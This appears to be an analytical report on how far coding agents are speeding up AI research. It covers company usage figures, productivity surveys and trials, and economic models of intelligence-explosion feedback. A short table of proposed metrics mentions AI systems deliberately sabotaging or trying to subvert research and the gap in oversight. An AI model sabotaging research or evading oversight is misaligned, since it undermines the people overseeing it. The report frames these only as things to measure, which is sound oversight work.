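In September 2026, OpenAI published detailed figures on its research organization's use of coding agents. At the start of the year, the median member made only modest use of them. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth. The agents' total running time stayed below the staff's working time until June, but by mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Running time doesn't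 measure output, however, because a day of agent time can produce anything from nothing to what would take a person a week.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that model family, reports that the share of research compute used to run coding models inside the company grew 100-fold in six months. It gives no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%. The announcement cautions that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

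In the September report, OpenAI also used Epoch's list of research tasks to sort the agents' tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, by type of work. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the tokens. This fits the evidence that agents are weak at choosing research directions, but token counts can understate agents' influence on planning, because a decision that determines months of work may take only a paragraph to write.

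Agents have also replaced some human help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI does not think the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. These declines are better signs of usefulness than the number of tokens, because researchers would have gone back to their colleagues if the agents' answers had not worked.

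OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the models' abilities and risks, describes a test of the same skill on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, scored 68%, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5. People still have to step in during more than half of the longer tasks that agents complete.

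### Code and experiments

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

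Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The company does not reward staff for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad their code, though a model may still use more lines than a person would for the same job. Many employees, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

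Even when agents write good code, it may do a job that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the gain is the value of the fixes themselves, which may have been worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

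OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, shortly after the company paused some of its training for two weeks. Agents may have contributed, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown a great deal, which lets researchers run more experiments with or without agents.

Epoch AI used public code to estimate the output of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the estimates for each contributor's working days. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of those days. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that was only two days out of 101. It was about 1% in the second half of 2025, for which there was far more data.

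The estimates are rough. On a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also regards them as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

### What researchers say they gain

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to what it would have been without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra clean-up and tool-building. The median answer was about four times as much output. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

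METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded.

The two measures differ because people start doing tasks that AI makes faster. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI does not affect. In the other 10 hours, an agent helps build charts and dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 120 hours, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the charts and dashboards are worth only as much as 20 hours of the main work, the week produces the value of 50 hours of main work instead of 40, an increase of 25%. METR considers value closer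 to what matters for the pace of research, although people find it harder to estimate.

Even the lower figures are open to doubt. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may not be typical. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR suggests that knowing about earlier overestimates may have made them more realistic. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

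### What experiments have measured

METR's doubts about self-reports come mainly from a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them roughly a fifth faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

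This result is dated because the tools have improved enormously since then, but the gap between perception and measurement is still relevant. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial period. The survey respondents and trial participants were mostly different people doing different work, so the results could both be correct, but the trial is a reason not to take such memories at face value.

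METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new participants finished 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without it.

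The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the trial measured. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from accepting tasks without AI. Paying more would help, but persuading skilled people to work without agents costs more as the agents improve.

Neither trial took place inside a leading AI company or used 2026 models. The available evidence makes it plausible that AI doubles the value of many technical workers' individual work, and possibly more than doubles it for the heaviest users at AI companies, but no experiment has confirmed either gain. The survey is also already old for this field. In METR's small trial on a fixed research task, people using Claude Fable 5 needed about half as much time as those using Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February.

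### The Luna training run

What an agent saved is sometimes easier to see in a single job. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Developers post-train a model after its initial training to give it particular skills and ways of behaving.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how a researcher used a "fairly under-specified prompt" in Codex to ask Sol to find the right training settings, choose suitable chips, start the training program and check that everything was running correctly. OpenAI says Sol did all of this. Kathy Shi, a researcher at the company, said a team of senior researchers might previously have worked on such a task.

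OpenAI employee Jason Liu later explained that people had already used most of the training recipe's settings to post-train Sol itself. Sol's task was to adapt them to the smaller model and run the job, not to devise the recipe. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps an extra two weeks.

| Part of the work | Who did it |
| --- | --- |
| Deciding to build Luna and writing the request | People |
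| Devising most of the post-training recipe | Already done for Sol |
| Adapting the recipe to Luna | Sol |
| Choosing chips, starting the run and checking it | Sol |

Designing a training recipe is harder than adapting one. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that Sol closed about half the gap between the base model and its developer's finished version on a shortened PostTrainBench, which allowed five hours and one chip per attempt. OpenAI found that its models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and could not yet reliably design and carry out a full recipe for different models and goals. METR also evaluated Sol and judged that it would not enable fully automated AI research.

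An agent that saves two people two weeks of work is useful, but its effect on the release date depends on the rest of the project. If a model takes 26 weeks to build and test, and the agent shortens that by two weeks, the project takes about 8% less time.

### Amdahl's law and the code-review bottleneck

Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of computers, gives the general rule. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the speed-up of the whole is:

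speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and agents do 90 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 9, so the project takes 19 hours, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the other 10 hours would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed ten times.

| Share of work that agents speed up | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Upper limit |
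| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

When agents speed up only half of the work, making them another ten times faster adds almost nothing. Extending them to the other half helps much more. The first row also shows how someone can truthfully say that AI makes coding ten times faster even though the value of their work less than doubles.

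The law also predicts that people's time will shift toward whatever the agents cannot do. In the 100-hour example, the work that stays human rises from 10% of the total time to 53%. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate to take up more of people's effort and become the main bottlenecks.

Anthropic has already reached this point with code review, because Claude can write code faster than engineers can read it. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, with 36 spent writing code and 4 reviewing it. If output rises eightfold and each line still takes as long to review, review takes 32 hours, leaving 8 for directing the agents. If output rises tenfold, review takes all 40 hours.

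A company can relax this limit by reviewing less carefully, which lets more errors through, or by automating some of the review. Anthropic now has Claude automatically review proposed code changes before they merge. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. People had missed those bugs, so this is a substantial improvement on human review alone, but the tool would still have missed most of them.

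The bottleneck can also move outside engineering. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. If agents produce ten times as many promising results, someone still has to decide which ones deserve a large training run.

Amdahl's law can underestimate the speedup from agents because it assumes that the work stays the same. Agents may make some steps unnecessary, or replace careful planning with many quick trials. The law can also overestimate the speedup if agents create extra work, such as finding subtle errors in code that no person wrote.

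### Has AI progress itself accelerated?

OpenAI says many of its staff have the impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it does not expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast as its figures on code and experiments. It has not published an estimate of how much agents affect that pace.

Public measures show faster progress. Anthropic cites METR's time horizons, which once doubled about every seven months and now double about every four, so their yearly growth has risen from roughly threefold to eightfold. Epoch AI fitted different curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

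But agents may not have caused the acceleration. Epoch attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, when Claude still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so people must have done most of the work on it. AI companies have also expanded quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

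Some of agents' contributions are easier to identify. OpenAI reports that Sol rewrote and optimized the kernels it uses to run its models for customers. Sol also launched and monitored the training of a component that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Improvements like these let the company run more agents on the same chips, but they do not make a model more capable.

If agents have sped up research in every field, public records of discovery should show it. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds a sharp rise in discoveries in computer security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. METR confirmed that AI found at least 18 of the 39. Public work on making algorithms more efficient, which is closer to AI research, shows no similar rise.

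If AI companies are keeping better algorithms secret, the public record does not include what agents contribute. METR also suggests that people may have spent more money on searching for vulnerabilities, or that models may be better suited to finding them. If either is true, agents contribute less to AI research than the security figures might imply. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without data from the companies.

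### Proposals for better data

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics of four kinds:

| Kind | Metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; comparisons of AI systems, people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance |
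| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI involvement in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; real attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Organization | Number of researchers and differences in their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute as a share of research spending; actions that AI systems may take without approval |

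About two-thirds of these concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. Chan and colleagues want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. This gap could widen as a company speeds up its research, and measuring productivity alone would not reveal it.

No single metric is enough. A fall in the number of researchers, for example, could mean that agents had replaced them or that the company had changed its priorities. Combinations of metrics are more informative. It would be a clear warning if AI systems took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in their work became more common. Time-tracking software could show whether researchers were moving from writing code to checking it, but it would miss how tiring the checking was and would raise privacy concerns.

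Staff surveys are among the easiest metrics to collect, but the wording matters. In one of their sample questions, Chan and colleagues ask for the percentage speed-up on each type of task. METR's results suggest that such answers would overstate the gain in value. METR recommends asking about value instead, and surveying managers or people who study productivity as well as the researchers.

Companies may not want to publish everything, since some metrics would reveal their strategy or embarrassing failures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Outside groups could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources.

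The list from Cunningham and colleagues has a narrower purpose, which is to work out how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement. They ask companies for:

- The training compute of models released after 2024. Without it, estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from about 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year when they include every stage of training. Over two years, that is the difference between a 12-fold gain and a 100-fold one.
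- Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately.
- Spending on experimental compute, by area of research and over time.
- Spending on inference compute for research, for which they found no public data at all.
- Total research spending, with a price index of the company's own, because compute gets cheaper while wages do not.
- The share of technical advances that AI systems produce.

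METR (2026), a note by two of the economists, says the companies released much useful data in the first half of 2026 but could release far more. Most of the items on the note's list are ordinary accounting figures that a company could compile from its own records. The last item would be the most direct evidence of what agents contribute, but also the hardest to define. If one researcher suggests an idea, an agent tests a hundred versions of it, and another researcher notices why one works, the company would need a rule for dividing the credit before it could report a number.

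## When automated research would speed itself up

Good's intelligence explosion may never happen if each improvement in AI makes the next one harder to find. Economists have long studied this problem in other industries, and their equations show how strong the feedback from better AI would have to be to overcome it.

### Why a full staff of AI researchers may not be enough

In agriculture, computer hardware and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because the easy discoveries came first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the main forces that could hold back automated AI research.

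Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, its algorithmic efficiency is growing at 100% a year, and each doubling of efficiency makes further percentage gains twice as hard to find. After one doubling, the same staff would raise efficiency by only 50% a year. If the company replaced them with 1,000 equally good AI researchers, its research would be fully automated, but progress would slow at the same rate.

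Suppose the company runs a million AI researchers, and progress is proportional to their number. The growth rate jumps a thousandfold. But after about a year, efficiency has also risen a thousandfold, and growth is back to 100% a year and falling. This one-time leap would be enormous and have serious consequences. For progress to keep accelerating, the AI workforce has to grow in number or ability fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty.

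A million is a plausible figure. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days per day, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI researchers would need about as much computing power to run as today's models.

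### The loop in three steps

Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, if everything else stays the same. The version they use for their estimates has three steps:

1. *Research effort improves algorithms.* Effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. Let *b* be the percentage increase in the yearly gain in efficiency when effort rises by 1%. The gain also depends on how far the algorithms have already come. Let *a* be its percentage change when efficiency starts out 1% higher and effort stays the same.
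2. *Better algorithms raise capability.* Let *c* be the percentage increase in capability when efficiency rises by 1% and training compute stays the same.
3. *Capability adds research effort.* Let *d* be the percentage increase in effort when capability rises by 1%.

A 1% rise in efficiency therefore affects the next year's gain in two ways. It changes the gain directly by *a* per cent. It also raises capability by *c* per cent, which raises effort by *c* · *d* per cent, which raises the gain by *b* · *c* · *d* per cent. The total feedback is the sum:

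*F* = *a* + *b* · *c* · *d*

Progress accelerates if *F* is greater than 1. If efficiency is 1% higher, the yearly gain must also be 1% larger just to keep the percentage growth rate the same. A gain that is more than 1% larger makes the growth rate rise. If the elasticities stay constant and *A* stands for efficiency, then

growth rate of *A* = *k* · *A*^(*F* − 1)

where *k* is a constant that depends on outside inputs such as the number of human researchers.

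| Total feedback | Growth rate after a tenfold gain in efficiency | After a hundredfold gain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.63 times the original | 0.40 times | Progress slows down |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 1.58 times the original | 2.51 times | Self-sustaining acceleration |

A modest change in one elasticity can move a company from the top row to the bottom one. With invented values of 0.3 for *a*, 0.5 for *b*, 2 for *c* and 0.5 for *d*, the total is 0.8. If AI then becomes more useful in research, so that *d* rises to 0.9, the total rises to 1.2.

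The elasticities can also fall again. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which agents quickly improve one part of the training process until that part no longer matters much. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Feedback above 1 today would therefore not guarantee years of acceleration.

### Why rapid progress is weak evidence

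Burtsev (2026) independently derives a similar threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder and calls the result a reproduction number, as in the study of epidemics. The effect of a small improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. This resembles Yudkowsky's comparison to a nuclear reactor.

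In the simplest form of Burtsev's model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company could therefore be improving its models quickly while each gain contributed less than the last. Another could cross the threshold and show nothing unusual for some time, because amplification starts slowly. A steep benchmark curve therefore does not show whether a company has crossed the threshold.

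The time needed to build each new generation also limits the speed. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most about 44% a year, however many researchers the company has.

A whole industry can cross the threshold before any single company does. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and improvements passing from one to the other add 0.4 in each direction. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs all carry improvements between companies, so data from one company could understate the feedback.

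### An estimate of today's feedback

Nobody can measure all four elasticities directly. Cunningham and colleagues get around part of the problem by rearranging the condition. If *a* is less than 1, then *F* is greater than 1 exactly when

[*b* / (1 − *a*)] · *c* · *d* > 1

The part in square brackets is called the return to research, and it can be estimated from history. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, rising effort must be exactly offsetting the rising difficulty of research, and the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to a 2024 study, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has also tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1.

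They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. They define capability so that each additional point on the index multiplies it by the same factor. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives a *c* of about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

The condition becomes 1 × 6.5 × *d* > 1, so *d* has to be greater than about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by about 15%.

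The actual effect seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in output. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% a point. The left side of the condition is then a little under 0.6. Reaching 1 would have taken roughly a tenfold gain in productivity over the same 16 points.

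### Which inputs are guesses

Every number in this calculation is uncertain, and some of the errors are large enough to reverse the result.

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency matters most. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. An estimate that includes every stage puts growth at tenfold a year, which would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and the whole product to about 1.2, above the threshold. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed. The calculation leaves out the compute companies use to run research agents, which has increased enormously at OpenAI. If effort has been growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, the original return of 1 would fall to about 0.5.

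The value of 6.5 comes from the effect of more training compute. Using it for *c* assumes that doubling an algorithm's efficiency helps as much as doubling the compute. Some past algorithmic improvements worked much better in large training runs than in small ones, so 6.5 may be too high for a company whose supply of chips has stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have favoured such improvements because compute was growing. With a fixed supply, researchers might find methods that suit it better.

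The estimate of 9% has several problems:

- The fourfold gain is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4%.
- It applies to people's work, which is only part of research effort. The same gain in total research effort would be smaller.
- The survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the difference between two other models.
- An average can hide a recent rise. If productivity had gone from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those points would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold.

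Only the last of these, though an important one, suggests that the feedback could already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues expect that *d* is rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is much too rough to serve as a warning, and is most useful for showing what companies would have to measure.

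Better algorithms can also speed up research by making existing models cheaper to run, so a company can afford more AI researchers of the same quality. This second route could push the total above 1 even if the main loop fell short. METR's speedrun experiment suggests that the effect is currently weak, because agents that could spend more money stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars.

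### An explosion from software alone

The calibration covers research that people and AI do together, while a separate set of models starts from the point at which AI does all of it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out an influential version in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask whether AI could keep improving its own software while its developer's stock of chips stayed the same.

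Chan and colleagues, who include both Eth and Davidson, give the equations for a simple case. Once research is fully automated, doubling the efficiency with which models run lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort then grows in proportion to efficiency, so *c* · *d* is 1. The condition for acceleration reduces to

*r* = *b* / (1 − *a*) > 1

Eth and Davidson compared how quickly AI software had improved with how quickly the number of researchers had grown. They concluded that software had probably improved faster, which would put the return to research, *r*, above 1. In that case, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months.

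Chan and colleagues report later estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the data are limited, and in two of the areas the 90% interval extends well below 1.

Chan and colleagues use the averages from this study to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate:

- The averages are 1.40 for *b* and about −0.01 for *a*, which gives a total feedback of 1.39.
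- Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long.
- The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings.
- If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates suggest, this takes about 17 months in total.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The value of 1.40 for *b* may be too high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that *b* is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and take time to coordinate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect". If *b* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. An error in *r* would be more worrying. The supply of chips grew quickly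 during the years Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers in the estimates may have come from extra compute.

Other errors go the opposite way. Most estimates of *r* leave out improvements to post-training and scaffolds. They also count researchers without considering that one brilliant AI researcher might achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not.

The two sets of models disagree less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, while Ho and Whitfill's averages are about 1.4. If research were fully automated, a return of 1 would give steady exponential growth and a return of 1.4 would give acceleration. Before full automation, *c* · *d* is a little under 0.6 by the rough estimate above. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives about 0.8, which is still too low for acceleration. The comparison is inexact because Cunningham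 and colleagues include chips in research effort, while Ho and Whitfill count only researchers.

According to Ord, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, also models the transition to full automation. People and AI share the work in the model, and AI's share rises as the systems become more efficient, so full automation arrives gradually.

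### Too many researchers to use at once

All these models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are, so going from 10 million AI researchers to 20 million helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible and gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test each change before starting on the next one.

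Trammell therefore adds another input, the technology for dividing up research and recombining the results. Software that coordinates teams of agents is one example. The useful amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of coordinating them. This leads to three possible outcomes if *r* is above 1:

| How fast coordination improves | Effect of automating research |
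| --- | --- |
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The standard models hold, and progress accelerates |
| Faster than AI technology itself, but slower than research effort | Progress accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to support exponential growth | Progress may get faster, but does not keep accelerating |

Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately, so automating research could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But identical copies tend to have the same ideas, as the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study did, and a million copies could waste far more effort duplicating work.

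Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of agents work on a problem such as the nanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents stop helping, and whether better coordination software raises that size. Almost nobody has studied this.

### The loop through revenue and chips

A software explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips, but AI companies buy more chips every year. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats software as one of three loops that could drive rapid progress. AI can also help design and produce chips, and earn the money to buy them.

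Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these loops in a model of the whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

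The economists' article for a general audience, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (World Commerce Review), describes the condition in terms of money. Growth is explosive when every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

A version from Cunningham and colleagues shows how the economic loop adds to the software loop. If the only economic effect is that better AI pays for more training compute, the condition is

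[*b* / (1 − *a*)] · *c* · *d* + *y* · *c* > 1

Here *y* is the percentage increase in output when capability rises by 1%, and all of the extra output goes into proportionally larger chip purchases. In the last term, *c* is the effect of training compute on capability, which they assume equals the effect of better algorithms. With the rough estimate of a little under 0.6 for the software loop, the economic loop has to contribute only a little over 0.4. That would happen if each point on the Epoch index allowed 6% or 7% more spending on training compute. So the two loops could sustain acceleration together even if each is too weak to do so alone.

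It is unclear whether they already do. For a single company, *y* describes how much a better model adds to its budget. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but most of the money they spend still comes from investors. Those investors are betting on future models, so rapid growth in a company's budget doesn't show how much its latest improvement earned. AI's effect on the wider economy looks small so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

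The economic loop is also slower. A company can start using better software almost immediately, but new chips require factories, data centres and power. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests loops outside software may take 5 to 20 years to have their full effect, while a software loop could take months. The slower loop can still matter in the meantime because more chips would help the software loop too.

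### Full automation, acceleration and infinity

People use "intelligence explosion" for different events. Chan and colleagues mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. Both events are distinct from the full automation of AI research.

| Event | What happens | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
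| Full automation | AI research continues without people | AI systems that can do every necessary part of the work |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Growth keeps speeding up with outside inputs fixed | Total feedback above 1 |
| Infinity in finite time | Capability passes every finite level before a certain date | Unlimited improvement, and development cycles that shrink toward zero fast enough |

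The usual equations don't distinguish between the last two. Suppose total feedback is 1.2 and efficiency is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. The first tenfold gain takes about 20 months, the next takes 13 and the one after that takes 8. These times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite in about four and a half years. With constant elasticities, any total feedback above 1 makes efficiency infinite in a finite time.

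Ord argues that this comes largely from equations in which every tiny improvement feeds back instantly. In reality, a company has to build and train each new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time needed to build and train a system the generation time.

A delay in feedback can greatly change how capability grows. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If the feedback is instant, capability becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the gain arrives only at the end of each year, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but it never reaches infinity.

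Shorter generations do not necessarily change that. If the *n*th generation takes 12/*n* months (12, then 6, then 4, then 3), the total time still grows without limit, so only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. But if each generation takes half as long as the last, starting from 12 months, infinitely many fit into 24 months. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity only if the generation times add up to a finite total, no matter how large the gain in each generation is.

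No real company could meet this condition indefinitely. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now take three months or more. Companies can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but each cycle will still take some minimum time. Ord therefore expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when companies can no longer shorten the cycle.

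Many of these models also measure the efficiency of AI, not its intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because it produces ever more researchers of the same ability. The models may understate what would happen, since those researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But even a correct forecast of infinite efficiency would not directly predict how intelligent AI would become.

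## Limits set by computing power, data and diminishing returns

The feedback estimates in the models above come from years when AI companies were adding chips and data as well as researchers. Agents would add mainly labour, in far larger amounts than before. If research also needs more chips and data, each extra agent will contribute less than the last, and the feedback loop will weaken even if the agents are as capable as ever.

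### Too little compute for experiments

An agent can think of a hundred training methods in an hour, but testing which ones work takes computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share spent on final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5, at 9.6%. Roughly 90% went to experiments in a broad sense, including trial runs, AI-generated training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs also accounted for a minority of this spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai (12%) and MiniMax (23%).

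These figures are shares of spending, and the OpenAI total comes from investor documents that include a forecast for the last quarter. Experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs and waiting than final runs do, so their share of the actual calculations is probably lower than their share of spending.

Research might not stall without more chips, even if companies now spend heavily on compute. They may run many experiments because chips are a cheap way to get answers, and might plan more carefully if labour became almost free. The outcome depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a company uses when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage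 of the other.

A standard formula turns σ into a forecast. With labour *L*, compute *K* and equal weights,

research effort = (½ · *K*^ρ + ½ · *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* · *L*. Suppose a company adds AI researchers but no chips for experiments:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
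| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.3× effort | 30× | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

In the bottom row, a million researchers would achieve hardly more than a hundred times the original staff.

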